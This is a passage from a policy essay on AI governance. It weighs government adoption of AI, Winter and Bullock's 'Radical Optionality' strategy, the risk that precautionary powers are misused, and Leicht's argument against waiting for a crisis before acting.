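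How much using AI helps officials recognise advances depends on what they use it for. A ministry that summarises letters with a chatbot will learn that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, but very little about what AI can do in biology or hacking. It may even become overconfident if it judges all AI by an old model that its procurement rules allowed it to buy.

Security is the most serious objection. Forethought itself warns that someone could exploit the government's AI systems to subvert its decisions, that agencies might deploy unsafe systems, and that faster adoption could accelerate an arms race. A foreign government that relied on American models would also risk losing access to them if Washington cut it off, as it did in June. These risks are manageable for tasks where a person can check the result, such as finding flaws in code. They are much harder to accept in decisions about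 arrests or military targets, where an official under pressure may approve the system's suggestion without checking it.

It makes sense to start with better data systems and more technical staff, because they would still be useful if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Contracts for specific AI tools might not be.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, combine many of these measures into a general strategy. They think governments can avoid choosing between regulating AI now and leaving it to the market by preparing to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. Their argument has five assumptions:

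- There is a real possibility of AI that transforms society within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible rules.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some regulation, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Building the capacity to regulate takes so long that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time.

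Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, testing before release, definitions that officials can update, voluntary security standards for developers, and channels for sharing information with allies. They expect taxpayers to bear the costs, with a negligible burden on companies.

The strategy is attractive mainly because it shortens the response lag without relying on a prediction of any particular danger. Someone who doubts that AI will transform society could reject the first assumption and still support several of the measures, such as whistleblower protection, which is cheap and also useful against ordinary misconduct. No government has adopted the whole package, so the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for its parts.

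Two of the claims go too far. Mandatory tests could delay a small developer's product by months, which is not negligible. Winter and Bullock also write that if the stakes are as high as they suppose, almost anything that slightly improves the odds will be worth doing. This argument has the usual weakness of arguments from a very large loss.

A more worrying objection is that a government may misuse powers it acquires as a precaution, or extend them to new purposes. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977, partly to limit what presidents could do in the name of an emergency. In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use the law to impose tariffs, which he applied to most imports. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law didn't allow this, but by then importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year. An official with the power to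 stop the release of a dangerous model could likewise use it to punish a company that had offended the White House.

Leaving such powers out of the law does not remove the danger. The Commerce Department had no special power over dangerous models in June 2026, so it used export controls against Anthropic. A narrower power, with a published standard and a quick appeal to a court, might have restrained the department more than export controls did. Powers to collect information are safer than powers to forbid things, although officials could still leak trade secrets or favour one company over another. A legislature worried about misuse could pass the reporting and testing measures now and give any power to block a release an expiry date.

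### Should anyone wait for a wake-up call?

Many people who want new AI policies accept that politicians won't adopt them yet, and expect a visible shock to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht calls this plan risky because a suitable shock may never come. Good safeguards might prevent the small harms that would have served as warnings, so that the first serious attack comes from people determined enough to get around those safeguards. Near misses rarely make national headlines, and job losses could build up too gradually for any single month to cause alarm.

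Even a disaster might not lead to better AI policy. If an attack disables a hospital's computers, the hospital has to restore them before anyone asks how the attackers wrote their code. By the time investigators establish that AI was involved, politicians may already have passed a law on hospital security and turned to other issues. A shock might also draw attention to a less important danger. Leicht gives the example of a deepfake that causes a stock market panic and leads to rules about deepfakes. Leicht thinks the first shock will have the most influence, because politicians will have taken positions by the time of the next.

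ChatGPT and Mythos give some reason to be less pessimistic about politicians' attention. Both got politicians to act without a disaster, ChatGPT because it was popular and Mythos because of the flaws it had found. Politicians' attention also returned in April 2026 after Mythos, and again in September after the Hugging Face attack, so they had not lost interest after the first shock.

Leicht's doubts about how people use the attention are better supported. After ChatGPT, Congress passed almost none of the AI bills its members proposed in 2023. The European Parliament's negotiators acted quickly because they were already working on a draft law, and their first proposal was about copyright rather than dangerous abilities. After Mythos, the US government went from a voluntary scheme to a ban in less than two weeks.

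A shock therefore seems most useful to people who have already drafted a workable measure. Being able to show quickly that AI was involved also helps, and Leicht recommends investing much more in that ability. Incident reports would be one way to build it. In September 2026 the public was worried enough that OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. No legislature had a law ready to make the promise binding, and the terms OpenAI announced two months later were narrower.
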